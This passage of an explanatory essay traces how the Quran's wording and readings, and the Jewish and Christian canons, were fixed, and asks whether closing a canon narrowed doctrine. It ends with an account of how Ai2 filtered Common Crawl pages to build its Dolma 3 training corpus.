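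The drop from 411 to 28 is weak evidence of a decline, because the differences between the counts have a lot to do with the scholars' loyalties. Al-Farra and Qutrub were near contemporaries, but al-Farra belonged to the Kufan tradition, which looked back to Ibn Masud, while Qutrub strongly favoured readers from Basra. Only a little more than half of Qutrub's book survives, but even doubling his count would leave it at a quarter of al-Farra's.

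Ibn Masud's prominence also depends on the kind of book. Al-Nahhas named him more than three times as often in his book on the Quran's grammar as in his book on its meanings. But Ibn Masud dropped from second to tenth among the people named most often, because the grammar names many more people. Melchert took the figures for the grammar from its index, which also includes citations unrelated to alternative readings.

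We therefore cannot use the counts to measure how fast interest in Ibn Masud's text faded, but they show that an Egyptian grammarian was still citing him regularly three hundred years after Uthman had the other copies burned.

### A text for argument but not for prayer

Although Ibn Masud's wording was no longer acceptable in worship by the ninth century, jurists could still cite it in legal debate.

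During the pilgrimage to Mecca, Muslims walk back and forth between two hills, Safa and Marwa. The standard text of Quran 2:158 says there is no harm in making this walk, while the versions attributed to Ibn Masud and Ubayy say there is no harm in *not* making it. Ata ibn Abi Rabah, a jurist who died in about 732, cited Ibn Masud's codex to argue that the walk was voluntary and a pilgrimage was valid without it.

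Al-Tabari disagreed. He thought that anyone who left out the walk had to go back to Mecca and complete it, and that nobody was entitled to add a word to the text. Besides this argument from the rasm, he repeated a grammatical one from al-Farra, that the extra "not" might be redundant, as it is in 7:12, where God asks Satan what prevented him from "not" bowing down. On this view, even Ibn Masud's wording would not make the walk optional.

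The variant at 2:158 is one of Burton's better examples. Muhammad's widow Aisha is supposed to have told her nephew that if pilgrims could omit the walk, the verse would have said there was no harm in not doing it. Ibn Masud's codex reportedly contained exactly this hypothetical wording, which is suspicious. Shah replies that if jurists had been inventing variants to win arguments, we would expect far more variants with legal consequences. He also finds that jurists usually cited these variants alongside other evidence and seldom made a case depend on them. This is a good answer to Burton's general theory, but someone may still have invented this particular variant.

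The Hanafi school of law, which grew largely out of Kufan jurisprudence, had the most reason to keep Ibn Masud's variants. Harvey traces their legal use from Ibrahim al-Nakhai, a Kufan jurist who died in 715, to Hanafi writers of the eleventh century. These writers had to explain how a wording outside the standard text could have any authority. But its nearly Quranic status also helped them in debate, and they eventually included it in the school's legal theory. According to Shah, most Hanafis accepted such variants as legal proof, though other jurists disagreed about this.

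### How variety moved into the readings

Kufans accepted Uthman's text but kept part of Ibn Masud's version within it. They followed the rasm where Ibn Masud's wording contradicted it, and kept his choice of vowels and dots where the rasm was ambiguous. Edmund Beck, a historian of the early readings, found this pattern in al-Farra's commentary, and Melchert thinks Dévényi's figures confirm it.

Reciters in other cities also had their own traditions, and the rasm allowed many readings. Many of the differences affect only pronunciation. Van Putten gives five ways of reciting 26:39, in which officials ask people whether they will gather, and all five mean the same thing. Other differences change the sense slightly. In 1:4, God is either the "possessor" or the "king" of the day of judgment, depending on the length of one vowel. In 4:140, either God "has sent down" a revelation or the revelation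 "has been sent down".

Muslims traditionally trace the accepted readings back to Muhammad, who is reported to have allowed more than one way of reciting. Some historians think most of them arose as people interpreted an ambiguous script. Both explanations are probably partly true. The Kufan evidence shows people carrying an older way of reciting into the new text, but some reciters plainly made their own choices. Khalaf, who died in 844, passed on the reading of an earlier Kufan, Hamza, and also had his own, which Muslims now accept as a separate reading.

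### Washing or wiping the feet

The best-known reading with practical consequences is in 5:6, which tells believers to wash their faces and their hands up to the elbows, and to wipe their heads, before prayer. The question is whether the next phrase, "your feet up to the ankles", goes with "wash" or "wipe".

The rasm is the same in either case. What differs is a short vowel that shows the grammatical case of "feet":

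- With *a* (*arjulakum*), "feet" is a direct object like "faces" and "hands", so believers should wash them.
- With *i* (*arjulikum*), it has the same ending as "heads", so believers should wipe them.

The seven readers whom Muslims later treated as standard split evenly. Nafi, Ibn Amir and al-Kisai had *a*, while Ibn Kathir, Abu Amr and Hamza had *i*. Asim's student Hafs transmitted *a* from him, and another student transmitted *i*. The split does not follow regional lines, since Asim, Hamza and al-Kisai all belonged to Kufa.

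Sunnis now wash their feet and Shiis wipe them, and van Putten connects the difference to this vowel. But the vowel did not determine what individual scholars concluded. Al-Tabari preferred *i*, because "feet" comes right after "heads", yet he held that "wipe" in this verse also covered washing. Al-Nahhas said the two readings were like two separate verses. Jurists also had reports of what Muhammad had done, so they did not have to settle the ritual by grammar.

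Both readings of 5:6 remained scripture because both fit Uthman's rasm. Ibn Masud's wording of 2:158 mattered at least as much in practice, but it needed extra letters, so al-Tabari could dismiss it as an addition. Muslims still disagreed about rituals after Uthman's codification, but it limited which wordings they could treat as the Quran when they did.

### Ibn Mujahid's seven readings

Early in the tenth century, a reciter had many authorities to choose from. Abu Ubayd, a scholar of the early ninth century, had reportedly surveyed twenty-five. Al-Tabari covered more than twenty in a separate book, now lost, and chose freely among them. In a modern study of his commentary, Zayd Maharish found 236 places where al-Tabari judged two readings equally good. Al-Tabari also overruled each of the seven readers later accepted as canonical at least once.

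Ibn Mujahid, who died in Baghdad in 936, limited his most famous book to seven readers, one each from Medina, Mecca, Damascus and Basra, and three from Kufa. Melchert thinks his main innovation was to accept almost everything these seven had recited, whereas earlier scholars had ranked one reading above another. Shady Nasser's *The Second Canonization of the Qur’ān* (2021) examines sixty-six variants that Ibn Mujahid recorded but considered invalid, mostly because he thought someone had made a mistake in passing them on.

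As his title suggests, Nasser regards the choice of the seven readings as a second canonization, after Uthman's. Jeffery went further and said that two viziers, guided by Ibn Mujahid, fixed the seven in 934. If Jeffery were right, a government would have imposed the standard readings on an expert's advice, as happened with the rasm.

Two trials from these years appear to support Jeffery's account. The authorities tried Ibn Miqsam in 934 for reciting readings that fit the rasm and Arabic grammar but that nobody had used before. In his defence he named three philologists of the previous century who had done the same. A student of Ibn Mujahid answered that it had been permissible for them but no longer was. The authorities also tried Ibn Shanabudh, who had recited companions' wordings that did not fit the rasm, and forced both men to recant.

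But Melchert points out that the court was enforcing older rules against both men, not punishing them for going beyond the seven. One rule barred new readings based only on grammar, and the other barred reciting variants outside Uthman's text. Ibn Shanabudh broke the second rule by reciting such variants as scripture, whereas scholars could safely fill their commentaries with quotations from Ibn Masud because they were only discussing them.

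Ibn Mujahid also did not say that only his seven readings were acceptable, and he wrote two other, more general books on the subject. These are Melchert's main reasons for thinking that later scholars, not Ibn Mujahid, made the list exclusive. One leading disciple, Ibn Abi Hashim, thought the Kufan reader al-Amash deserved a place more than Ibn Amir of Damascus did, but kept to his teacher's list out of respect for precedent. In 987 or 988, the Baghdad bibliographer Ibn al-Nadim gave "the Seven Readers" their own section and put al-Amash and many others under aberrant readings. The grammarian Ibn Jinni, who died in 1002, complained that most people now divided the readings this way.

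The reason the list caught on is uncertain. By the later tenth century, scholars connected with rival courts in Iran and Aleppo were writing books on the seven, so no single ruler can have been responsible. Melchert guesses that specialists liked material that was difficult but not impossible to master. This seems plausible, since a teacher can examine students on seven readings much more easily than on twenty-five.

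Melchert and Nasser disagree less than the word "canonization" suggests. According to Chahdi's 2022 review of Nasser's book, Nasser himself describes a long collective process in five phases, with Uthman's text the first and Ibn Mujahid's selection the second. They still differ on how much weight to give Ibn Mujahid's book, and Melchert has the better case. Other scholars in Ibn Mujahid's lifetime carried on much as before, and the first clear evidence that people treated the seven as a closed list dates from about fifty years after his death.

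### The ten readings and the Cairo edition

Even then, not everyone regarded the list as closed. A geographer writing around 985 counted thirteen readings in use and said most authorities considered them all correct. In Nishapur, Ibn Mihran, who died in the early 990s, wrote two books on ten readings. In the eleventh century, Makki, a scholar in Cordoba, reported that people in eastern cities had not abandoned readings outside the seven.

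The next phase in Nasser's scheme narrowed the seven readings further. Each reader had taught many students, whose versions often disagreed. Al-Dani (d. 1053) and later al-Shatibi kept two transmitters for each reader. Ibn al-Jazari (d. 1429) then added three readers: Abu Jafar of Medina, Yaqub of Basra and Khalaf of Kufa. Ibn al-Nadim had classed Abu Jafar as aberrant more than four centuries earlier. The ten never entirely replaced the seven. A seventeenth-century bibliography lists 155 books on a specific number of readings. Almost half cover seven, a little over a quarter cover ten, and the rest cover other numbers from one to fifty.

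The last phase was the Cairo edition of 1924. Its editors printed a single reading, that of Asim as transmitted by Hafs, and most later printed Qurans are largely based on their edition. They took the spelling from medieval handbooks on the rasm, mainly one by a student of al-Dani, rather than from the oldest manuscripts. Van Putten finds the result fairly accurate, though it gives the long *a* its own letter more often than early scribes did.

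Hafs's version of Asim's reading is now by far the most common in the world, but its success was not always predictable. Al-Tabari ignored it, and when Asim's students disagreed, he recognised only the other main transmitter. Muslims in much of North and West Africa still recite Nafi's reading as transmitted by Warsh, and a version of Abu Amr's is still used in Sudan. Specialists still learn the rest of the ten readings and must recite them to a teacher in person to earn a certificate.

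## Whether doctrine became more uniform after each closure

Most Muslims today read the Quran in one wording and one reading, but they belong to different sects and law schools. Sharing a text evidently did not make their beliefs uniform, although the people who fixed scriptures often hoped it would. Hudhayfa reportedly wanted a standard Quran to keep Muslims from quarrelling, and Athanasius closed his list partly to restrain rival teachers.

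Historians hold two main views of how closing a canon affected the range of teachings within a community. One is that the range narrowed, because teachings lost their support when the books behind them fell out of use. The other is that people kept disagreeing, but about what an agreed text meant instead of which text to follow.

### Lost books and inventive readers

Historian Bart Ehrman's *Lost Christianities* (2003) makes the popular case that doctrine narrowed. Christians of the second and third centuries disagreed even about how many gods there were, with some saying one and others two, thirty or 365. Many of these groups had their own gospels or letters of apostles. The group Ehrman calls proto-orthodox won the struggle, chose the canon and wrote the creeds, and most of its rivals' books disappeared. Almost every modern church descends from that group, so Ehrman thinks the differences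 among churches today are small compared with those of the second century.

Ehrman builds on Walter Bauer, who argued in 1934 that in places such as Edessa and Egypt the earliest Christians held views that bishops later called heresy. Critics have found many of Bauer's local claims weak because he often argued from silence. His general point about early diversity has held up better, and Rome is a well-documented example. In *Das Neue Testament als kanonisierte Heterogenität*, Lampe describes second-century Roman Christians as scattered house churches that taught widely varying doctrines. He says they mostly got along because they often did not know what the others believed.

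In *Religion and Bible*, the historian of religion Jonathan Z. Smith (2008) restates his 1978 argument that a canon differs from a list or a catalogue because people hold it to be complete. New situations keep arising that the text does not mention, so interpreters need "exegetical ingenuity" to apply it to them without adding anything. *Magical Persistence*, an article on the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, quotes Smith's shorter definition of canon as a process of "limitation and of overcoming that limitation through ingenuity".

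This ingenuity may be older than closure. According to Levinson (2009), in *The Canon as Sponsor of Innovation*, people in ancient Israel were already challenging authoritative texts in writing. In the Ten Commandments, for example, God punishes children for their parents' sins, while Ezekiel insists that he does not. Both passages are in the Bible, so closing the canon preserved the disagreement and left later readers to explain it.

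Halbertal thinks that sealing the Hebrew Bible transferred authority from prophets to scholars. The Shalom Hartman Institute's *Torah from Heaven*, a summary of one of his lectures, explains why this made room for controversy. If two people who claim to bring God's word contradict each other, one must be a false prophet, whereas two scholars can disagree and both remain scholars. But Halbertal also gives a reason to think that closing a canon narrows doctrine. In the introduction that Sinai 6000 reprints, he says that canons create monopolies over who deserves a hearing, and that "canon and heresy are twins".

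Ernst Käsemann, a German New Testament scholar, applied a similar argument to the churches in 1951. After the Second World War, many Christians hoped that reading the Bible together would help reunite them. Käsemann replied that the New Testament canon, as historians find it, is a basis for many confessions and not for the unity of the church, because its books record several different understandings of the faith. *Die Bildung des Schriftkanons als Formprinzip der Theologie* quotes his conclusion that this explains why all the present confessions appeal to the same canon.

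Ehrman and Käsemann are partly measuring different things. Ehrman asks how far apart Christian teachings were, while Käsemann asks how many churches can find support in one collection. A religion could lose its most extreme teachings while splitting into more groups, so both men could be right. Still, the evidence for each view would differ. If closure narrowed doctrine, a teaching that relied on an excluded book should have faded after people stopped reading it. If closure shifted disagreement to how the accepted books should be interpreted, opponents should have quoted the same passages against each other.

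### Jewish sects and rabbinic disputes

Josephus describes three Jewish schools from before 70 CE: the Pharisees, the Sadducees and the Essenes. They disagreed about fate and life after death, and the Pharisees followed ancestral traditions that the Sadducees rejected because they were not in the written Torah. The Dead Sea sect, which most scholars identify with the Essenes, used a 364-day calendar, so its festivals fell on different days from those at the Temple. By the time of the Mishnah, around 200, these groups are no longer visible as organised parties, and the rabbis quoted in the Mishnah belong to one movement, though they argue constantly.

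The calendar fits well with the view that closing the canon narrowed doctrine. Jubilees prescribes a 364-day year, and rabbinic Judaism kept neither the book nor the calendar. But in about 68 CE the Romans destroyed the settlement of the sect that used this calendar, so we cannot tell whether the calendar would have survived if the sect had.

The dispute over resurrection fits the narrowing view less well. Pharisees and Sadducees disagreed about it while reading the same Torah. The rabbis addressed the dispute in the Mishnah by denying a share in the world to come to those who reject resurrection, rather than by removing a book.

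Cohen argues that the sects had defined themselves largely by their attitudes to the Temple and lost much of their purpose when it burned. The rabbis at Yavneh then created a society that could tolerate disputes without forming sects. His explanation gives the canon little role in the change. The historian Martin Goodman doubts that the Sadducees and Essenes vanished so quickly. Nearly all our later evidence comes from writings that rabbis and Christians preserved, and they had little reason to keep news of either sect.

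The Mishnah often records an opinion that the majority rejected. One reason given in the tractate Eduyot, in a passage that Hershman reprints, is that a later court might want to rely on the minority opinion, even though the law follows the majority. Rabbi Judah gives almost the opposite reason. If someone claims to have received such a teaching, people can tell him that it comes from a rabbi whose colleagues overruled him.

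A story in the Babylonian Talmud shows the limits of rabbinic tolerance. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is pure, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy, that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. Scholars like to quote the story up to this point because it supports Halbertal's account of authority passing from prophets to interpreters. But the rabbis then burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and put him under a ban.

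The rabbis allowed much more variety in ideas about God than in law. Halbertal compares three later conceptions of God. In the midrash, the rabbis' imaginative commentary on scripture, God has human feelings and even a human form. For Maimonides, the twelfth-century philosopher, God is an unmoved mover, as in Aristotle. The mystics of the Kabbalah described God as a dynamic organism with many aspects. Halbertal thinks these conceptions have little in common except that each interprets the same canonical texts. All three came after the biblical canon had closed, so closure did not make Jewish theology uniform.

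### The Karaites and the Talmud

Jewish practice did become more uniform, but most of the evidence comes from centuries later and concerns the Talmud. In an article that Hershman also reprints, the historian Haym Soloveitchik explains that the Palestinian and Babylonian Talmuds hardly competed while their readers lived in different empires. The Muslim conquests of the seventh century put about ninety percent of all Jews under one government, and the heads of the two groups of academies began to struggle for supremacy. By about 825, the Babylonian Talmud had won. Muslim rule had helped to give most Jews a common law, though the caliphs had no interest in Jewish doctrine.

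The Karaites, who emerged in the same period, accepted the Hebrew Bible but rejected the authority of the Talmud. Their opponents, the Rabbanites, accepted both. Jonathan Berkey, in *Textual Aspects of Religious Authority in Premodern Islam*, cites the Karaites as evidence that Jews divided over texts and not over ideas of God. But the two groups divided over the Talmud, which was not part of the biblical canon. Both read the same twenty-four biblical books, and some of the Masoretes who perfected the vowel signs may have been Karaites.

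The Karaites rejected the rabbis' interpretation of scripture in order to return to its plain words, but they found that they had to interpret those words too. Exodus 35:3, for example, forbids people to kindle a fire on the Sabbath. Rabbanites lit their lamps before sunset and let them burn. Early Karaites understood the verse to forbid any fire that was still burning, so they sat in the dark. Al-Qirqisani, a tenth-century Karaite scholar, admitted that hardly any two Karaites agreed about everything. In the fifteenth century, some Karaite leaders permitted Sabbath lamps while others continued to forbid them.

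This is good evidence for relocation. It also suggests that a shared tradition of interpretation produces more agreement than a shared canon does, although the Karaites were a minority without academies as powerful as the Rabbanite ones.

### Christians who quoted the same verses

When the dispute over Arius began around 318, Christians already widely accepted the four gospels, most of Paul's letters and the Jewish scriptures. In the Greek translation of Proverbs 8:22, divine Wisdom says that the Lord "created" her. Both sides took Wisdom to mean Christ. Arius concluded that God had created the Son, and Athanasius replied that the verse referred to the Son's human body. Arius's supporters also quoted Jesus's statement in the Gospel of John that the Father is greater than he is, while their opponents quoted his statement in the same gospel that he and the Father are one.

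Athanasius later described how the bishops at Nicaea tried to rule out Arius's view in biblical language. Each time they proposed a phrase, Arius's supporters whispered and winked at one another, because they could interpret it to fit their own view. The bishops therefore adopted a word that is not in the Bible, *homoousios*, meaning "of one substance". Athanasius was a partisan and probably invented or embellished the winking. But he had no reason to invent the difficulty of excluding Arius's view in biblical language. His opponents complained that *homoousios* was unscriptural, so it would have been easier for him to say that the Bible had settled the matter.

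About seventy years after Athanasius's list, Vincent of Lérins, a monk on an island off southern Gaul, asked why Christians should need the church's interpretation if the canon of scripture was complete and sufficient. He answered that scripture is so deep that people understand it differently, until there seem to be as many meanings as readers. As examples he named teachers from Novatian in the third century to Nestorius in his own time, and he complained that heretics quoted the Bible on almost every page. His remedy was to follow what all Christians had believed, everywhere and always.

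Vincent provides strong evidence that disagreement continued after the canon was closed, but weaker evidence that closure caused people to disagree about interpretation, because several of the teachers he lists lived before the closure. Around 200, Tertullian had already advised Christians not to debate heretics from the scriptures, since such debates never produced a clear winner.

In the fifth century, Christians divided over how Christ could be both human and divine. This split offers a test of whether a church's canon determines its doctrine, which Ehrman and Käsemann do not discuss. The Church of the East spoke of two natures and the Syriac Orthodox of one united nature, though both used the Peshitta, with its shorter New Testament. The Ethiopian and Coptic churches have different biblical canons but took the same side as the Syriac Orthodox. If the list of books had largely determined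 doctrine, the churches' divisions should have matched the differences between their lists much more closely.

Some teachings disappeared, as Ehrman says. No large modern church has thirty gods or rejects the Jewish scriptures as the work of a lesser god. But Marcion's followers still had communities in Syria three centuries after the church in Rome expelled him. Theodoret, the bishop who replaced the Diatessaron with the four gospels, claimed to have converted more than a thousand of them. They had their own shorter canon, so they kept their books even when other Christians agreed on a longer one. Their use of those books ended because of preaching, laws against heresy and the loss of their churches.

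Lampe dates the hardening of boundaries in Rome to the end of the second century, when a single bishop emerged as head of the city's Christians, long before Athanasius's list. He also finds that the earliest Christians usually separated over conduct. Opponents of the Montanists, for example, objected to their ecstatic style of prophecy and the influence of women in their communities, not to a different creed. His main exception is Paul's dispute over the Jewish law. The growth of a church that could supervise its members therefore explains much of the narrowing, and the canon was one tool such a church could use.

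### The Lord's Supper at Marburg

The Reformation came more than a thousand years after most churches had agreed on the twenty-seven books. In 1529, Martin Luther met the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli at Marburg to settle their differences. They agreed on fourteen articles and most of a fifteenth, but not on whether Christ's body is physically present in the bread of the Lord's Supper. Luther wrote "This is my body" on the table in chalk and insisted that the words be taken literally. Zwingli thought "is" meant "signifies" and quoted John 6:63, where Jesus says the flesh is of no use.

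According to Lampe, the New Testament contains support for both men. He distinguishes three views of the meal:

- In the tradition that Paul quotes in 1 Corinthians 11, the bread and cup recall Christ's death.
- Paul himself believes that the risen Christ is present as the host at the table.
- An early layer of John 6 identifies the bread and wine with Christ's flesh and blood, but the gospel's final editor added verse 63 to make the passage metaphorical.

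Lampe concludes that from the start the canon contained reference texts for every later doctrine of the Lord's Supper, from simple remembrance to the Catholic belief that the bread and wine become Christ's body and blood.

Parts of Lampe's argument are open to question. Other scholars think Paul already believed Christ was present in the bread and wine, and the editorial history of John 6 is a reconstruction. Lampe also wants today's churches to share communion despite their differences, which gives him a reason to find variety in the New Testament. He admits that modern historians who welcome early diversity may have their own bias. But his case does not depend on every detail, because Luther and Zwingli could both quote passages from the canon in good faith to support their views.

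The list of books did matter in the dispute over purgatory. At a debate in Leipzig in 1519, the Catholic theologian Johann Eck defended purgatory by citing 2 Maccabees, which praises prayer for the dead. Luther replied that the book was not in the Jewish canon and so could not prove a doctrine. Protestants later rejected both purgatory and the book's authority. But Luther had questioned that authority when an opponent used the book against him, so the doctrinal dispute influenced the canon at least as much as the canon influenced the doctrine.

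Catholics answered the Protestants much as Vincent had answered the heretics, by appealing to the church's tradition. The Second Vatican Council still joined tradition to scripture in the 1960s, and *The New Testament Canon* (2022) quotes the council's statement that both flow "from the same divine wellspring". Protestants who rejected the authority of tradition had to agree on interpretation by other means, such as written confessions of faith, and Lutherans and Reformed Christians wrote different ones.

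### Civil war under one Quran

In 656, about a decade after Uthman's decree, rebels from Egypt and Iraq killed him in his house in Medina. Islamic sources list the burning of the Qurans among the rebels' complaints, along with his appointment of relatives as governors and his use of public money. A civil war followed over who should rule. If Uthman hoped a standard text would keep Muslims united, it did not do so for long. But they were fighting mainly about power, and would probably have done so with any text.

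In the traditional accounts of the battle of Siffin in 657, both sides appealed to the Quran. Syrian troops close to defeat raised copies on their lances and called for God's book to judge between them and Ali. When Ali accepted arbitration, some of his followers left him, quoting the Quran's statement that judgment belongs to God alone, and became the Kharijites. According to al-Tabari, Ali answered that the Quran is only writing between two covers, and that it does not speak unless men speak for it. We cannot be sure that Ali said this, since al-Tabari wrote more than two centuries later, but whoever composed the reply understood the relocation argument long before Smith.

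Later sects disagreed in the same way. Muslims who believed in free will could quote 18:29, which tells people to believe or disbelieve as they wish, while their opponents could quote 76:30, which says that people will nothing unless God wills it. Verse 3:7 says who knows what the Quran's ambiguous verses mean, but the answer depends on where the reader pauses. If the reader pauses after "God", only God knows, but otherwise "those firmly grounded in knowledge" know as well. Many Shiis identify these people with their imams, the successors of Ali whom they regard as divinely guided.

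Sunnis, Shiis and most Kharijites divided over leadership, sin and salvation while accepting essentially the same Quran. Disputes about the text itself were unusual, though Kara mentions the Maymuniyya, a Kharijite splinter group that reportedly denied that the chapter about Joseph belonged in the Quran.

The caliph al-Mamun had less success imposing a doctrine about the Quran than Uthman had standardizing its wording. In 833, al-Mamun ordered judges and scholars to affirm that the Quran was created by God and not eternal. Supporters cited 43:3, where God says he has "made" it an Arabic Quran. The scholar Ahmad ibn Hanbal refused, even when he was flogged. About fifteen years later another caliph began to abandon the policy, and most Sunnis came to believe that the Quran was uncreated. A government could inspect written copies much more easily than it could control how scholars understood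 them.

Islamic law narrowed slowly. Sunni jurists founded many schools in the eighth and ninth centuries, and most died out, including al-Tabari's. The four that survived were the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafii and Hanbali schools. Each trained its own jurists and preserved its own rulings, and in 1265 Sultan Baybars of Egypt appointed a chief judge from each. The schools generally accepted one another as legitimate, much as the rabbis of the Mishnah had accepted colleagues who disagreed.

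Uthman's decree limited the wordings that jurists could cite as scripture, but a legal school's survival depended much more on having students, endowed colleges and rulers willing to appoint its judges.

### Hadith as a second scripture

The Quran did not give jurists every detail of how to pray or how to punish a thief, so Muslims increasingly looked to hadith. Reinhart writes in *Juynbolliana, Gradualism, the Big Bang, and Hadîth Study in the Twenty-First Century* that the major hadith collections became their "second scripture", often more important in practice than the Quran.

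Each hadith consists of a report and a chain of people who passed it on. In Reinhart's example, Muhammad says that travel deprives people of sleep, food and drink, so travellers should hurry home once they finish their business. Abu Hurayra, one of his companions, told this to Abu Salih, who told Sumayy, who told the Medinan jurist Malik, who wrote it down in the eighth century. Scholars compiled biographies of thousands of these transmitters to judge whether they were honest and could have met each other.

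Historians disagree about when these reports gained their authority. In what Reinhart calls the "Big Bang" account, many Muslims devoted themselves to preserving the Prophet's words from the beginning. In the gradualist account, which he prefers, early Muslims relied on the Quran and on rulings by respected figures. In the late seventh century a minority began collecting reports systematically, and they took a long time to persuade other Muslims that only the Prophet's example should count alongside the Quran. One reason to doubt the Big Bang account is that Abu Hurayra is the source of 5,374 hadith and Ali, who knew Muhammad far longer, of only 536.

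If the gradualists are right, Muslims fixed the wording of the Quran and then gradually acquired a second scripture, the reports about the Prophet, whose contents remained open for much longer. Muslims then disagreed over the contents of these reports as well as over interpretation. Kara finds strong evidence that Sunni law schools edited reports to agree with their own rulings, though he does not think they often invented whole reports. Sunnis eventually gave special status to six collections of reports, and Shiis had others that included the sayings of their imams.

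Berkey compares the Quran and hadith with the Torah and Talmud, and adds that the commentaries also helped define the community in both religions. Christian creeds and church councils had a similar function, although the comparison is looser because no single Christian collection corresponds to the Talmud. All three communities produced new authoritative writings outside their canons, which qualifies Smith's argument that interpreters apply a closed canon to new situations without adding to it.

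Several of the deepest divisions concerned these later writings or the authority behind them. Karaites rejected the Talmud, Protestants rejected the binding force of church tradition, and Sunnis and Shiis relied on different hadith. But the later writings did not cause every split. The followers of Ali and his opponents were fighting before either side had hadith collections, so their collections grew out of an existing division.

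### Nikon's corrections

Russian church leaders later changed their service books, which contain the words and instructions for worship and which people already knew well. These books are not part of the biblical canon, so the change resembles Uthman's codification more than the closing of a list of books.

Nikon became patriarch of Moscow in 1652 and soon began bringing Russian worship into line with Greek practice. He ordered people to cross themselves with three fingers instead of two, sing "alleluia" three times instead of twice, and spell the name of Jesus with an extra letter. In the creed, his editors removed the word "true" from a phrase about the Holy Spirit. The editors claimed to be restoring ancient texts, but scholars later found that they had relied heavily on recent Greek editions printed in Venice.

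Nikon's opponents, who became known as Old Believers, agreed with him about the Trinity and read the same Bible. They thought the old rites had made their ancestors holy, and could cite a Moscow council of 1551 that had cursed anyone who did not cross himself with two fingers. The older standard had also been set by decree, and a century of use had made it sacred to them.

A council in 1666 and 1667 deposed Nikon for other reasons but kept his reforms and condemned those who rejected them. The government besieged a dissenting monastery for eight years. In 1682 it burned the priest Avvakum, the Old Believers' best-known leader, and it then made persistent dissent a capital crime. Thousands of Old Believers burned themselves to death to avoid capture. Others fled to remote regions, where they copied the old books by hand. Millions of Russians were Old Believers by the nineteenth century, and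 the Moscow church lifted its condemnation of the old rites only in 1971.

The Old Believers also divided among themselves. No bishop had remained with them, so they could not ordain new priests. Some accepted priests who left the official church, while others decided that true priesthood had ended and did without most sacraments. The priestless groups then disagreed about whether anyone could still marry. The revision was meant to produce uniformity, but it led to doctrines that nobody in Russia had held before.

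Smith discusses a theory that helps explain what was unusual here. Kendall Folkert, a scholar of Jainism, distinguished texts whose authority depends on some other activity, most often ritual, from texts that people treat as authoritative in themselves. He thought one text of the ritual kind could often replace another. Nikon seems to have assumed something similar about service books. But the Old Believers show that worshippers can treat the exact words of a ritual as irreplaceable because they have repeated them all their lives.

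Uthman succeeded where Nikon failed, even though the tsar's government had far more power to punish people. Timing probably explains some of the difference. Uthman acted within about twenty years of Muhammad's death, when few people owned a complete written Quran and many could keep reciting as they already did within his rasm. Nikon changed printed books and daily gestures that Russians had used for generations. But this is an inference from two very different cases, and reformers can sometimes replace a text after long use, as the Syrian bishops eventually did with the Diatessaron.

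### How much did closure itself cause?

A simple comparison of doctrine before and after closure would exaggerate the effect of closure. First Things' *Canonization and charism* quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that most canons closed because groups were struggling for control of a community. If he was right, canons tended to close when disagreement was unusually intense, and some of that disagreement would probably have died down anyway.

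Rulers' decisions explain the decline of Arius's doctrine better than the canon does, because his supporters had never depended on a different New Testament. In 380, thirteen years after Athanasius issued his list, the emperor Theodosius ordered his subjects to follow the faith of the bishops of Rome and Alexandria. Christians who rejected the Nicene Creed lost their churches within the empire, but they survived for another two centuries in kingdoms whose rulers shared their beliefs. The Visigoths of Spain officially gave up those beliefs in 589, after their king had converted.

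The surviving records may also lead historians to underestimate the diversity that existed before closure. The groups Ehrman calls lost Christianities are lost partly because the winners did not copy their books, and we know about many of them only from hostile descriptions or chance finds such as the Nag Hammadi codices. Historians may underestimate the diversity after closure too, since most writings came from educated leaders who wanted to appear united. We have no way to compare how varied the beliefs of ordinary Jews were in 50 CE and 250 CE.

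Doctrine could also change greatly while the canon stayed the same. Halbertal describes how, from the eighteenth century, many Jews stopped justifying their values by reference to a shared text. They took new ideas from the Enlightenment and Zionism, and Zionist schools emphasized the Bible over the Talmud, but nobody altered the list of biblical books. A thousand-year period after closure includes many other changes of this size.

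Three religions are a small sample, and they are not independent. Christians inherited the Jewish scriptures and many ways of reading them, and Muslims knew that Jews and Christians had quarrelled over their books. The same pattern in all three could therefore come from closure or from one tradition's influence on the next.

A few clear cases show that a fixed scripture is not enough to produce uniform doctrine. Rabbanites and Karaites shared a Bible, Luther and Zwingli shared a New Testament, and the parties at Siffin, as far as we know, shared a Quran. The claim that closure removed particular teachings needs evidence about each teaching. It is plausible for the calendar in Jubilees, since the book and the practice disappeared together, but the Roman army reached Qumran before any rabbi is known to have rejected the book.

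## How developers choose a training corpus

Historians have to infer from scattered evidence how ancient communities selected their books. Some AI developers have published counts of what they removed from a training corpus at each step, although the companies behind the best-known chatbots generally have not.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has published one of the most detailed accounts of how a training corpus was chosen. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how it assembled Dolma 3 Mix, the pretraining corpus for its Olmo 3 language models. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records that Ai2 has released the data and documented its use, so others can check the account.

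Some newer open projects made fewer decisions of their own. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, relies mostly on filters that earlier projects built. According to *FLUX* (2026), projects that draw on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, have much the same design and differ mainly in how aggressively they filter. Dolma 3 is therefore a reasonable guide to how open projects select text, but perhaps not to commercial corpora, which outsiders cannot inspect.

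### Removing pages by rule

Ai2 started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. They contain 252.6 billion documents, each of them the text of one page on one visit. Ai2 then applied a series of simple rules:

| Filter | What it removes | Documents removed | Share of starting pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | Addresses on blocklists for spam and adult content | 2.3 billion | 0.9% |
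| Length | Very short and very long documents | 103.4 billion | 40.4% |
| Symbols | Documents with too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 billion | 22.1% |
| Repetition | Documents that keep repeating themselves | 32.1 billion | 12.5% |
| Lines | Documents with nothing left once phrases such as "items in cart" are gone | 7.1 billion | 2.8% |
| Language | Documents that a classifier does not recognise as English | 6.2 billion | 2.4% |
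| Sentences | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or too many odd ones | 9.3 billion | 3.7% |

About 38.7 billion documents survived, or 15 percent. (The removals add up to some three billion too many, so the figures for individual filters are approximate.)

All this cost about $11,300 in rented computing, or less than five cents per million documents. There were too many pages for anyone to read, so people used their judgement in choosing the rules and thresholds. A page with only four sentences fails the last rule, however good the sentences are. Ai2 took its sentence rules from an earlier project and kept only the two that improved the data in its tests.

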